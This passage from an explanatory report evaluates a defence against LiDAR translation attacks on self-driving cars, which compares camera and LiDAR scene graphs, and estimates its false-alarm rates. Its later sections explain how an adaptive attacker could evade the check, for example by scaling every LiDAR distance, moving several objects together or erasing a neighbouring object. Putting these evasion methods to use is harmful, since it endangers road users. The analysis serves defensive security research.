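r_C(i, j) ≠ r_L(m(i), m(j)).

To avoid the ambiguity of "in front of", each edge in the invented scene's graphs records which object is nearer to the ego vehicle and whether the two are close together, meaning that their distances from the ego vehicle differ by less than 10 metres. The attacker moves the van from 25 to 50 metres in the LiDAR data and leaves the camera data unchanged.

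| Pair | Camera graph | LiDAR graph after the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and van | Car nearer, far apart (15 m) | Car nearer, far apart (40 m) | Same |
| Car and bicycle | Car nearer, far apart (18 m) | Car nearer, far apart (18 m) | Same |
| Car and truck | Car nearer, far apart (35 m) | Car nearer, far apart (35 m) | Same |
| Van and bicycle | Van nearer, close (3 m) | Bicycle nearer, far apart (22 m) | Changed |
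| Van and truck | Van nearer, far apart (20 m) | Truck nearer, close (5 m) | Changed |
| Bicycle and truck | Bicycle nearer, far apart (17 m) | Bicycle nearer, far apart (17 m) | Same |

Two of the six edges change, those linking the van to the truck and to the bicycle. The van is the only object on both edges, and moving the truck or the bicycle alone couldn't explain both changes. The comparison therefore identifies the van, even though its box still matches the camera perfectly.

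The graphs also contain some information about where the van should be. If the other three LiDAR positions are right, the van must be between 20 and 28 metres away for all six edges to agree with the camera. Hallyburton and Pajic propose that software use this kind of reasoning to work out which manipulation would explain the inconsistencies, but they don't give an algorithm for it.

The moved object is harder to identify when only one edge changes. If the attacker had moved the van to 30 metres, the only difference would be that the bicycle is nearer than the van, and moving the bicycle could have the same effect. The comparison also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. The same two edges would change if the LiDAR were correct and someone had altered the camera image.

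Some errors that would affect a comparison of distances don't change coarse relations. In this example, the camera model's distances could all be a third too short or three times too long without changing any edges. An error that affects only one object is more serious, because the van and the bicycle swap places if the camera model overestimates the van's distance by slightly more than 12%.

Camera graphs may also be incomplete. The geometric functions can label every pair of objects, but a vision-language model prompted for a scene graph may include only the relations that stand out. If it omits the relation between the van and the truck, the camera graph has no edge to compare with the LiDAR edge between them. A program that treated missing edges as conflicts would raise many false alarms. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software explicitly output "unknown" when it lacks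 the evidence for an answer, which would make it easier to tell missing edges from conflicting ones.

Hallyburton and Pajic say that unmatched edges need further evaluation to determine whether sensor noise or an attack caused them. They suggest using a graph neural network for this, but didn't build or test one. Such a network passes information along the edges of a graph and could learn from examples which disagreements are harmless. It would label each node and edge as consistent or inconsistent.

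A scene with a single car has no pairs of objects unless the graph includes the ego vehicle. *GraphPilot* always gives the ego vehicle a node, so each object could have at least one edge. However, an edge such as (van, close to, ego vehicle) is a rough distance test on one object. It requires estimating distance from the camera, much as in the tests that compare monocular distance with the LiDAR.

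A defender could instead run a monocular 3D detector on the image and apply the same geometric functions to the camera and LiDAR boxes, which would give both graphs the same vocabulary and the same complete list of pairs. But the relations would contain less information than the positions they came from, so comparing the positions directly might work better. Building the camera graph with a separate model makes most sense if that model predicts relations more reliably than a detector estimates distances. Hallyburton and Pajic assume that context makes it more reliable, but they don't compare it with a monocular 3D detector.

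### The demonstration

Hallyburton and Pajic describe their paper as early work and its experiments as a feasibility study. They present one CARLA scene in detail. Like the invented scene above, it contains a nearby car, a van and a bicycle at middle distance, and a distant truck, though the paper doesn't give their distances.

They report that the camera graph and the LiDAR graph agree on the unaltered data. They then moved the van's LiDAR box away from the ego vehicle while keeping its projection matched to the camera. After the move, the relation between the van and the truck differed between the graphs, an inconsistency they describe as easy to identify.

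The appendix adds two scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of real traffic recordings. In one, the attack moves a pedestrian away from the ego vehicle, and in the other it moves a van away. (The caption for the second scene also says "pedestrian", apparently by mistake.) In both scenes, the comparison showed inconsistencies between the camera graph and the altered LiDAR graph.

These are case studies, and the paper reports neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. The researchers say they analysed multiple scenes and chose the CARLA one as representative, but they don't say how many there were or whether the method failed on any of them. The attacker was also not adaptive, because the researchers moved the objects to evade box matching rather than the graph check.

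Nodes are also easy to match in the CARLA scene. Its four objects belong to four different classes, so the word "van" identifies the van. On a street with eight parked cars, a triplet such as (car, close to, car) wouldn't identify which two cars are close together, and the vision-language model would have to supply a box or some other identifier for each car.

The demonstration shows that an image can contain relations that contradict a frustum attack, and that an existing general-purpose model can extract them in at least a few scenes. This wasn't obvious in advance. But three scenes are very little evidence of how often the method works.

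### Was it the first method to detect these attacks?

Hallyburton and Pajic write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first single-platform approach shown to detect such attacks. A single-platform approach uses only one vehicle's own sensors, without help from other vehicles or roadside equipment. Elsewhere they drop this qualification and call it the first method to secure perception against attacks that exploit the different resolutions of two sensors.

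Their group's earlier work makes both statements hard to accept as they stand. *What Would Trojans Do?*, the 2023 study that compared LiDAR tracks with tracks from a monocular 3D detector, also used a single vehicle's sensors. Its fused 3D tracks stopped nearly all frustum translations in 171 recorded scenes. The 2025 paper cites that study for the attacks but not the defence.

Although the older method only discards a moved object and doesn't report an attack, the difference is small in practice, because a LiDAR track with no matching camera track is the evidence an alarm would need. However, the older method has to follow objects over several frames, while a graph comparison can work on a single image and a single LiDAR sweep.

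Hallyburton and Pajic may well have been the first to show that relations between objects can expose a frustum attack without using the camera to estimate distance in metres. The older defence has much stronger evidence, but it also deletes real objects that an attacker has hidden from the LiDAR.

### Later work

No direct follow-up appears to have tested the graph check on a larger scale. The same laboratory's later security research has mostly concerned how far vehicles and sensors in a group should trust each other's reports. *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic, 2026) reviews several such studies but doesn't mention the graph check.

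Their paper describes a tool that would make a larger test practical. It generates labelled camera and LiDAR data in CARLA and lets researchers rerun a scene with different traffic, weather or sensor positions. Ten minutes of simulated driving yielded 200,000 images, 50,000 LiDAR sweeps and 3.1 million labelled objects. A few thousand of those scenes, with and without a moved object, would be enough for a first estimate of how often the check succeeds in simulation.

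*Information Coordination as a Bridge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that resembles parts of the proposal. It matches objects across camera, LiDAR and radar before a language model reasons about the scene. It compares attributes such as position, velocity and class, merges them according to how reliable each source seems, and flags those that remain ambiguous. On nuScenes and Waymo recordings, it reached about 98% agreement between attributes.

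Liu and colleagues designed this system to resolve disagreements between sensors so that the language model receives a single coherent summary, whereas a security check must preserve those disagreements as possible evidence of an attack. A defender could use the software's record of which sensor supplied what, but the software compares objects one at a time and doesn't compare the relations between them.

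### Graphs built directly from point clouds

The LiDAR graph in the 2025 method depends on a detector, so it leaves out any object the detector misses. Hallyburton and Pajic wrote that they knew of no foundation model that could yet build a scene graph from a point cloud. They hope to develop a model that finds the objects and their relations in one step.

Such models already exist for rooms. *Object-Centric Representation Learning for Enhanced 3D Semantic Scene Graph Prediction* (2025) predicts relations such as "standing on" from three-dimensional scans, and *SGFormer++* (2026) uses the same family of data, which covers 1,310 scans of 478 indoor environments. These results don't carry over easily to a road, because the scans combine many colour and depth images of a room, while a distant van may return only a few dozen laser points in one sweep. The 2025 model also receives masks that separate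 each object's points from the rest, so it doesn't have to find the objects.

*La La LiDAR* (2025) introduces two large collections of scene graphs for outdoor LiDAR, based on Waymo and nuScenes. It uses them to generate artificial point clouds from graphs, but they might also help train a model that produces graphs from point clouds.

Park and colleagues come closer with SpatialLiDAR-LM, a language model that takes LiDAR points as input and needs no separate detector. It can answer questions that combine two relations, such as what is ahead of the bicycle on a given car's left, by giving the object's class and coordinates. They report that these coordinates are substantially more precise than those from earlier LiDAR-language models and multi-camera models. One might build a graph by asking such a model about every pair of objects, though they didn't try this.

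Its answers would have to be reliable, but similar models have given unreliable ones. Yang, Akkoyun and colleagues (2026), in *Do LiDAR Language Models Really Understand Spatio-temporal Relationships?*, tested two versions of a LiDAR-language model called B4DL with 10,000 questions about 150 nuScenes scenes. On multiple-choice questions, always choosing option A would have scored nearly as well as either version. Both versions also missed every case in which an object had moved left or right relative to the ego vehicle. They use a small and fairly old language model, Vicuna-1.5-7B, so a newer one might do much better.

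A defender may not need a learned LiDAR graph. The boxes already contain accurate positions, and a geometric function applies the same definition of "close to" every time. A learned model might recover an object that the detector missed, but it would place a moved van at the false position, just as the detector does.

Yang and colleagues' method for exposing these failures may be more useful here than the LiDAR models themselves. They paired scenes for which the same question has opposite correct answers, and counted a success only if the model got both right. The models frequently gave the same answer to both scenes. The camera side of the graph check needs a similar test, because in Hallyburton and Pajic's demonstration the image is identical before and after the attack. A vision-language model that always placed vans nearer than trucks, whatever the image showed, would have been right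 about the van and the truck in the CARLA scene.

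## How often would the graphs disagree when nobody is attacking?

A difference between the camera and LiDAR graphs is a useful warning only if the two usually match in ordinary traffic. Hallyburton and Pajic found that the graphs matched before the simulated attack in their main demonstration, but warn that noisy data can make graphs uncertain or incomplete and lead to wrong conclusions. Nobody appears to have measured how often camera and LiDAR graphs of the same road disagree without an attack, so any estimate has to rely on the known causes of disagreement and tests of similar systems.

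### Innocent causes

The two sensors cover different areas, and a camera may show a distant truck that returns almost no laser points. They also sit in different places, so a roof-mounted LiDAR may detect an object that a parked car hides from the camera. In each case, one graph has a node that the other lacks. In a scene with four objects, a missing node removes three of the six edges.

Timing errors can make the camera and LiDAR place the same object in different positions. A LiDAR that turns ten times a second needs 100 milliseconds for a full sweep, so it may measure an oncoming car 50 milliseconds before or after the camera's exposure. If the gap to that car is closing at 30 metres per second, the two positions differ by 1.5 metres.

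Errors in the camera's angle have larger effects. In *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026) built graphs from ordinary driving video with RoadScene2Vec, a program that uses a fixed calibration to project objects onto an overhead map. The positions became unreliable whenever a bump tilted the vehicle. In the four-object scene from the previous section, a dip of half a degree would make the truck appear 59 metres away instead of 45. But the tilt moves every object in the same direction in the image, so it doesn't change which of two objects appears nearer.

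Detectors also add their own errors. The detector in RoadScene2Vec missed some objects close to the ego vehicle and reported some pickup trucks twice, once as a car and once as a truck. Each duplicate adds a false node to the graph, with an edge to every other object.

Relation words cause disagreement even when both positions are right. In RoadScene2Vec, "near" means 18 to 30 metres away, while in *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) it means 10 to 16 metres. Even with a shared definition, a program might have to skip pairs of objects whose order is uncertain, such as those whose LiDAR distances differ by less than 15%, but this can hide evidence of an attack. When the attacker moves the van from 25 to 50 metres, its distance is within 15% of the truck's 45 metres. The program would then skip that pair, and only the van and the bicycle would appear out of order.

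Vision-language models can also produce relations that don't exist or attach relations to the wrong objects. *EmbodimentSemantic* (2026), a benchmark of robots handling objects, finds that models often output a plausible relation but assign it to the wrong pair of objects or reverse its direction. A reversed "in front of" looks the same as the result of a translation attack. *SceneGraphVLM* (2026), which generates graphs from video, reports that some models add many weakly supported edges.

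### False alarms with four objects

Suppose the LiDAR graph of the four-object scene is always right, and each of the six camera edges has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrong edge is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26.

A check that raised an alarm at any difference would therefore do so in 26% of ordinary frames.

Moving an object often changes several of its edges, so the software could instead require two conflicting edges on the same object. Each object has three edges, and the chance that at least two of them are wrong is

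3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.0073.

With four objects, the chance of a false alarm in a frame is at most four times this, or 2.9%. The exact figure is 2.7%, because two objects sometimes meet the condition in the same frame. If an attack has changed two of the van's edges, the check catches it in about 91% of frames. It misses the rest because a wrong camera edge can happen to agree with the false LiDAR edge.

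Requiring the alarm condition to hold in three consecutive frames helps much more. At ten frames per second there are 36,000 frames in an hour, so the vehicle would have about 0.027³ × 36,000 = 0.7 false alarms per hour. The chance of detecting the attack in any given three frames is 0.91³, or about 75%. If the attack continues, the alarm comes after 3.7 frames on average.

### Why this is too optimistic

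The three-frame rule has a low calculated false-alarm rate because the calculation assumes that errors are independent from frame to frame. Errors in relations probably persist across frames, as errors in monocular distance do. If they last as long as an arrangement of traffic, say five seconds, an hour contains only 720 independent chances for error, but 2.7% of them produce a false alarm, which gives 19 false alarms per hour instead of 0.7.

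*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) provides evidence that such errors are systematic. In this benchmark, models view computer-generated scenes of simple shapes and answer questions about five relations, such as which object is closer or taller. For each relation, a simple clue in the flat image, such as which object looks bigger, gives the right answer in exactly half the cases. GPT-5.5 answered 96% of questions correctly when the clue was right and 61% when it was wrong. This gap varied by only about a percentage point across three runs, so asking the same model again does little to remove this kind of error.

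Errors may last even longer in some systems. *SceneGraphVLM* can use its previous graph as context for the next frame, and according to the paper, errors in objects and relations may then carry over.

Errors also cluster within a frame. If the camera model misjudges the distance of one object, several of that object's edges may be wrong at once, which the two-edge rule treats as an attack. Suppose each object has a 2.5% chance of being misjudged, and that all its edges are wrong when this happens. About 5% of edges are still wrong overall, but the two-edge rule raises a false alarm in almost 10% of frames instead of 2.7%.

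Busy roads make things worse, because n objects have n(n − 1)/2 edges. The next table returns to independent errors of 5%.

| Objects | Edges | Frames with any wrong edge | Frames with two wrong edges on one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 26% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 45 | 90% | 44% |
| 20 | 190 | over 99.9% | 98% |

The number of conflicts required for an alarm therefore has to increase with the number of objects. With 20 objects, the software would have to require five conflicting edges on one object to keep false alarms to about 4% of frames. It would then miss a moved object if only three or four of its edges changed.

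### How often do models misjudge relations?

In tests on driving images, error rates have been well above 5%. *NuScenes-SpatialQA* asked six vision-language models whether one object was in front of or behind another, and all six scored between 49.8% and 50.9%, about the same as random guessing. These were fairly small models, and larger or more specialised ones have done better. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) tested several systems on nuScenes images, including its own model, which can call other software to help it answer.

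| System | Left or right | Front or behind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 67.6% |
| Tool-using model | 89.3% | 78.0% |
| Tool-using model, given one example | 87.2% | 83.1% |

A frustum attack leaves an object in the same direction from the camera, so the evidence is mostly in the depth order. The models are worse at this relation, and even the best depth-order result in the table has an error rate of 17%.

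Some of these errors may come from how the question is worded. *SURDS* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used stricter scoring, so random answers earned only about 9% to 12% on questions about two objects. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 69% on comparing distances but only 20% on questions about front and behind. This suggests that the model can often tell which object is farther away but applies a different meaning of "in front". A security check should therefore use questions about which object is nearer to the camera.

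Newer models do better on everyday and indoor scenes. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 91.6% of depth questions and 92.8% of relative-position questions correctly, but only 27.4% of distance questions. Distance answers had to be within 10% or 10 centimetres of the true value, whichever was larger. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports that several frontier models scored 90% to 100% on camera depth in a small sample. These results support Hallyburton and Pajic's assumption that a general-purpose model can judge relations more reliably than distances.

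These results may not carry over to traffic, where objects are farther away. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) found that small models represent some spatial relations well at 5 metres but less well at longer range. A model can also get the right answer without using the image. *SpatialChain* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 scored 93% on "in front of" but 76% on "left of", and suggests that the model can more easily guess "in front of" from how words usually occur together.

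The next table repeats the four-object calculation with some of these error rates. It again assumes independent errors, which flatters the three-frame rule.

| Wrong camera edges | False alarms per frame, two-edge rule | False alarms per hour, three frames in a row | Attacks detected in three given frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (assumed) | 2.7% | 0.7 | 75% |
| 8% (GPT-6 Astra, depth, not driving) | 6% | 9 | 63% |
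| 17% (tool-using model, one example) | 23% | 440 | 40% |
| 22% (tool-using model, no example) | 34% | 1,400 | 32% |

The check would be useless as an alarm at the error rates measured on driving images. At 8%, it might serve as one input among several, but not as a reason to brake.

A monocular 3D detector might provide a better camera graph. Suppose its distances have independent errors of 10%. It would put the van and the bicycle, at 25 and 28 metres, in the wrong order 21% of the time, but it would almost never confuse any other pair in the scene. About 3.5% of edges would be wrong, and two wrong edges on one object would be very rare. This isn't quite a fair comparison with the benchmarks, which may contain harder pairs. Still, distances with modest errors can give a fairly reliable order, so a defender should try a monocular detector before using a language model.

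Depth order also seems safer to compare than closeness. Dan asked models to draw each scene from above, and the frontier models' maps mostly kept the order of the objects but compressed depth relative to width. Maps by Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, kept only 0.31 of the true depth-to-width ratio. If a model compressed depth in the four-object scene by that much, four of the six pairs would change from "far apart" to "close together" without any attack.

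### Leaving the comparison to a program

A language model could check whether the two graphs conflict, but this would add another source of error. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) reports that people found the inconsistency in 79% to 87% of cases, depending on the number of labelled objects, while GPT-5 found it in 24% to 38%.

Language models do better with text than with images, but they still make mistakes. The three frontier models Dan tested answered 99% to 100% of questions correctly when they received the objects' ground coordinates and exact definitions of the relations. *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also supplied true positions, using graphs of real traffic, and asked harder questions, including some that required counting. GPT-5.4-mini alone got about 75% right, and letting a program answer the questions that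 had exact solutions raised this to 80.6%. Comparing edges between matched nodes has an exact solution, so a program should do it.

### Graphs from 850 recorded drives

Ramdhan and colleagues come closest to measuring how often the graphs disagree on real roads without an attack. They took 850 fifteen-second recordings from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset, and searched the graphs for traffic situations such as the ego vehicle following another within 30 metres in the same lane. They wrote each situation as a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events, then compared the results with those of simple rules applied to the dataset's maps and annotated object tracks.

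The software reported car-following in almost every recording when its graphs were made only from camera images. According to the rules, 295 of the 850 recordings contained no car-following, but the software reported it in about 270 of those. A single false report anywhere in 15 seconds was enough to count, so these figures show how quickly small errors add up over a drive, not the error rate per frame.

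Adding annotated positions, speeds and maps to the graphs raised the F1 score, which combines missed and false reports, from 0.24 to 0.61 out of 1. This improvement is partly circular, because the same annotations supplied the correct answers. When Ramdhan and colleagues ignored which vehicle the software had picked out, the score rose to 0.80, so much of the remaining disagreement came from matching camera detections to the wrong annotated vehicles or from broken tracks. Wrong matches were especially common in dense traffic and on streets lined with parked cars.

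This lesson also applies to a check between camera and LiDAR. If the software swaps two parked cars when it matches the nodes, it may find conflicts on both even though every position is right. The numbers don't carry over, because RoadScene2Vec uses a detector that wasn't trained specifically on driving data, and it assumes that every road has three lanes with the ego vehicle in the middle one. A modern system should do much better.

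### PhySense

The strongest test results for a defence based on relations come from PhySense, which Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) designed to detect attacks that make a camera system misclassify an object, for instance with a printed patch or projected light. It first estimates the objects' positions and movements in space, then combines three kinds of evidence about each object's class:

- inherent attributes, such as texture and size
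- behaviour over time, such as turning right, which a trained network recognises
- interactions between pairs of objects, such as one car trailing another, which fixed rules identify

A conditional random field, a statistical model of labels on a graph, combines this evidence. In its general form, it chooses the classes y that minimise

E(y) = Σᵢ u(yᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ v(yᵢ, yⱼ).

The term u measures how badly a class fits an object's own attributes and behaviour, and v measures how badly two objects' classes fit their interaction. If a detector labels an object as a pedestrian, but the object is the size of a car and follows another car down the road, changing the label to "car" lowers the total.

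Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on nuScenes, KITTI and their own CARLA recordings. It detected over 99% of misclassifications and corrected 98% on average. They also drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours and got similar results, though slightly lower because of occlusion. In a separate comparison, running PhySense changed the vehicle's path by less than 3 centimetres on average.

Their project page doesn't give a false alarm rate for these drives. Even zero false alarms in 8.6 hours would be little evidence that they are rare, since the true rate could still be about one every three hours.

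The 99% doesn't apply to translation attacks, because PhySense uses positions and movements to correct a wrong class, while a frustum attack leaves the class right and changes the position. A two-sensor check could still weigh evidence as PhySense does. It could give more weight to a conflict between a car and a truck 35 metres apart than to one between a van and a bicycle 3 metres apart, instead of counting every conflicting edge equally.

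### Can it run in a moving vehicle?

Comparing the graphs is easy once the software has matched their nodes. With 20 objects, it looks up 190 pairs, which takes a computer almost no time. The driving-rule monitor by Saxena and colleagues has to search for a matching part of the graph, which is much harder. They use a standard algorithm called VF2, assume that at most one part matches, and have not yet tested the monitor on automotive hardware. A two-sensor check would face a similar problem only if its camera model returned labels such as "car" without boxes, so the software had to match the nodes by their relations.

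Building the camera graph takes longer. *DSFlash* (2026), a fast scene-graph model, notes that few scene-graph studies report speed. *REACT++* (Neau and Falomir, 2026) reports the highest speed among existing scene-graph models, 20% faster than its previous version, with relation predictions 10% better on average. Both are general-purpose models, so a vehicle would need a version trained on depth relations in traffic.

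Some language-based driving models are fast enough to keep up with a camera. InsightDrive, a lightweight model, processes 16.3 frames per second, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Handling a graph as text can make such models much slower. In tests by *GraphPilot*, adding a full traffic graph to a driving model's prompt raised its time per decision from 57 to 1,259 milliseconds and its memory use from 18.3 to 39.6 gigabytes. Building the graph took about 40 milliseconds, but it was built from the simulator's own records, not from images.

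That model only had to read the graph, and language models usually take longer to write one. Even at 1,259 milliseconds per graph, three consecutive results would take 3.8 seconds, during which a car on a motorway travels about 95 metres.

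## How much harder does a graph check make it to add, hide or move an object?

The detection rates above assume an attacker who ignores the graph check and moves the van far enough to change two of its edges. An adaptive attacker knows which relations the software compares and tries to leave them unchanged. The check makes this harder by adding conditions that the altered data have to meet, which differ a good deal between adding, hiding and moving an object.

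An attacker who controls the LiDAR data but not the camera doesn't need to see the camera's graph to satisfy it. The unaltered LiDAR positions already give the true relations between objects, so malware in the LiDAR could test any planned position against them almost instantly. The check therefore requires little extra computation from the malware, and mainly limits where it can put a false or moved object. An attacker at the roadside would have to estimate the positions from another viewpoint, which is harder.

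### Adding an object

A false object in an empty part of the road produces a LiDAR node with no matching camera node. Comparing nodes is enough to expose it, and comparing edges doesn't help because the camera graph has no corresponding edges. Most of the fusion detectors that Hallyburton and colleagues tested already reject such objects, so a graph adds little.

An attacker can give a false object a possible camera match by placing it in the frustum of a real object. In the four-object scene, with a car at 10 metres, a van at 25, a bicycle at 28 and a truck at 45, suppose the attacker adds a false van at 15 metres and leaves the real van's points in place. The LiDAR now detects two vans in the same direction, and the camera detects one. If the software matches the camera detection to the real van, the false van has no match. If it matches the detection to the false van, the real van has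 no match, and the software might treat it as hidden from the camera by the nearer van.

The relations matter only in this second case, because the software compares the false van's edges with those of the camera's van. At 15 metres, the false van is too close to the car and too far from the bicycle, so two edges conflict. To pass the check, it has to stay within the same limits as a moved van.

A missing camera detection is weaker evidence against a false car behind the truck, because the camera couldn't see a real car there either. The false car does less harm in that position, but the tracker may start building a history for it. It would need a matching camera detection as soon as it seemed to come out from behind the truck.

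### Hiding an object

If the attacker erases the van from the LiDAR data, the van's node in the camera graph has no match, so the software can't compare its three edges. The three edges between the remaining objects still agree. A program that counted only contradictory edges would miss the change, so comparing relations doesn't make this attack harder. Detection depends on how the software handles unmatched nodes.

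A graph check can't treat every missing object as an attack, because LiDAR detectors miss real objects too. It could instead test whether there is an ordinary explanation for the miss. The van may block part of the truck at 45 metres, and a surface at that distance returns only about a twentieth as many laser points as it would at 10 metres. Neither explanation fits the car at 10 metres, because no other object is near enough to hide it and it should return plenty of points.

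If a large object close to the ego vehicle goes undetected, the miss is hard to explain as an ordinary detector error, and these objects are often the most urgent ones. Small objects are harder to protect, because a detector could plausibly miss a bicycle or a pedestrian at 28 metres. Even when ordinary error can't explain a missing node, the node's absence shows only that the sensors disagree, and the software still has to determine which one is right.

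### Moving an object

A moved object keeps its camera partner, so the software can compare all of its edges. In the optimisation problem for the frustum attack, the graph check adds the condition

r(p̄ⱼ, pᵢ) = r(pⱼ, pᵢ) for every other object i,

where pⱼ is the object's true position, p̄ⱼ is the false one and r is the relation between two positions. With n objects, this adds n − 1 conditions.

In the four-object scene, the edges record the objects' order and whether two objects are within 10 metres of each other. The next table shows how far the van can move without changing an edge.

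| Other objects in the scene | Relations compared | Room to move closer | Room to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, bicycle and truck | Order and closeness | 5 m | 3 m |
| Car, bicycle and truck | Order only | 15 m | 3 m |
| Car and truck | Order and closeness | 5 m | 10 m |
| Car and truck | Order only | 15 m | 20 m |
| None | Any | no limit | no limit |

The bicycle provides most of the protection against moving the van back. Without it, an attacker can move the van back 10 metres before it counts as close to the truck, or 20 metres if the software compares only the order. A lone van has no edges, so the graph check doesn't constrain it. This gap matters because a single car ahead is common on a motorway, and an attacker can wait for one.

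The 3-metre limit is also too strict to enforce. If the camera's distances have independent errors of 10%, the estimated gap between the van and the bicycle has a standard deviation of about 3.8 metres, more than the gap itself. A practical check has to allow for these errors. If it ignores the order of objects whose LiDAR distances differ by less than 15%, an attacker can move the van back about 7 metres instead of 3.

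Requiring two conflicting edges on one object reduces false alarms but gives the attacker still more room to move the van. The van can pass the bicycle, because that changes only one edge. A second edge changes when the van comes within 10 metres of the truck, so the limit is 10 metres, the same as without the bicycle. The attacker still runs some risk of detection, because a single camera error on another edge of the van or the bicycle can create the second conflict. With 5% of camera edges wrong, the alarm condition holds in about 18% of frames during the attack, compared with 2.7% normally.

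For comparison, directly checking the van's LiDAR distance against a camera estimate with a 10% error would limit the move to about 6 metres in either direction, however crowded the street is. The graph check sets a tighter limit only if other objects are at nearly the same depth as the van and the camera model is accurate enough to rank them by depth.

Finer relations would help, and lanes are promising. An object that moves along its frustum also moves sideways across the road, unless it is straight ahead. Suppose the van is one lane to the left, with its centre 3.5 metres from the line straight ahead of the camera. If the attacker moves it from 25 to 37.5 metres away, its centre is 5.25 metres to the left, on the boundary of the next lane. A camera model that could tell which lane the van is in would limit the move to about 12 metres, even with no other vehicles present. It wouldn't limit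 how far the attacker could move a vehicle directly ahead of the camera on a straight road.

### Is a crowded road safer?

Adding objects narrows the gaps between neighbours, but it also adds camera edges that can be wrong, so the software has to tolerate more conflicts. The next table assumes that the objects are evenly spaced in depth over 60 metres, that the software compares only their order, and that 5% of camera edges are wrong. The third column gives the number of conflicts one object must have before the software raises an alarm, if false alarms are to occur in about 4% of frames or fewer. The last column ignores camera errors during the attack.

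| Objects | Gap between neighbours | Conflicts needed for an alarm | Largest move without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 m | 2 | just under 30 m |
| 10 | 6 m | 4 | just under 24 m |
| 20 | 3 m | 5 | just under 15 m |

Having five times as many objects only halves the distance an attacker can move one without being detected. A more accurate camera model would improve these figures by allowing a lower threshold, so the model's accuracy matters at least as much as the number of objects.

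### Changing several objects at once

An attacker who can alter more than one object has other options, the simplest being to erase the bicycle and then move the van. This leaves the bicycle's camera node unmatched, but LiDAR could plausibly miss a bicycle at 28 metres. The attacker can then move the van back by up to 10 metres instead of 3, even if the software requires every edge to agree.

Moving objects together also preserves the relations among them. If the attacker shifts m of n objects by the same distance, only the edges between shifted and unshifted objects can change, and there are m(n − m) of these. In a scene with four objects, three edges can change if the attacker moves one object, four if the attacker moves two, three if the attacker moves three, and none if the attacker moves all four.

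The shift also doesn't have to be the same for every object. If the attacker multiplies all the LiDAR distances by 1.5, the car appears at 15 metres, the van at 37.5, the bicycle at 42 and the truck at 67.5. All six edges stay the same, although the ego vehicle has much less room than the LiDAR distances indicate. Any factor between about 0.67 and 3.3 leaves the edges unchanged. Coarse relations are useful because they tolerate a camera model that gets the overall scale wrong, but this tolerance also hides a LiDAR attack that changes the scale.

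Comparing each object's ratio of LiDAR to camera distance with the scene's median ratio also fails here, because the attack changes every object's ratio by the same factor. Comparing the LiDAR distances directly with those from a well-calibrated camera would catch the change, since every LiDAR distance is 50% too long. The software could also check the LiDAR points on the road and buildings, which the attacker would have to alter consistently too.

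The difficulty of these larger attacks depends on the attacker's access. An attacker using a laser would have to create or erase points fairly precisely in several directions at once. Malware that already rewrites the LiDAR's output can change four objects almost as easily as one.

### Detectors that check whether objects belong together

The closest experimental precedents are detectors that check a single camera's images for objects that don't fit their surroundings, such as a speed limit sign at a pedestrian crossing where a stop sign would be normal. A group at the University of California, Riverside, has built detectors of this kind and attacks that evade them.

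*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a detector called SCEME. It takes the regions of an image that an object detector marks as likely to contain an object and connects them all in a graph, with an extra node for the whole scene. A network passes information along the edges and produces a "context profile" for each region, which describes its appearance and how the other regions influence it. For each class, a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, learns what normal profiles look like. If the object detector labels a region "speed limit sign" but the autoencoder for that class reconstructs the region's profile poorly, SCEME flags the region.

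Li and colleagues measured performance with the ROC-AUC, the chance that a method gives a random attacked region a higher anomaly score than a random clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, SCEME scored 0.94 to 0.96 for objects misclassified because of digital changes, 0.98 for hidden objects and 0.87 to 0.89 for added ones. In a test with 1,000 altered stop signs, SCEME caught 74% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of clean regions.

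Relations account for only part of the detection rate. A version that used only each region's features, without the edges, still caught 64% of the stop signs at the same false alarm rate. Those features include the object's appearance, which a frustum attack on the LiDAR doesn't change in the camera image.

SCENE-BERT relies more heavily on relations. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, turn the detector's output into a sentence in which each "word" is an object's class and its position on a 3-by-3 grid. They hide one word at a time and have a language model predict it from the others. The image's score is the lowest confidence that the model gives to any object actually reported. With the detector Faster R-CNN, the ROC-AUC was:

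| Dataset | Objects per image | Misclassified | Hidden | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 2.3 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| MS COCO | 7.7 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

In the more crowded images, SCENE-BERT was hardly better than chance at detecting that an object had been removed. Yin and colleagues explain that removing one object from many barely changes how consistent the rest look. A two-sensor check has an advantage here because the camera still detects the object that is missing from the LiDAR data. But this advantage comes from the camera node that has no LiDAR match, and the relations among the remaining objects contribute as little as they do in SCENE-BERT.

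SCENE-BERT also missed changes that fit the scene, such as a bus reported as a car. Yin and colleagues argue that such changes are likely to be less harmful. That is reasonable for a wrong class but not for a wrong distance, since a van reported 10 metres from its true position can still fit the scene.

### Attacks that keep the scene consistent

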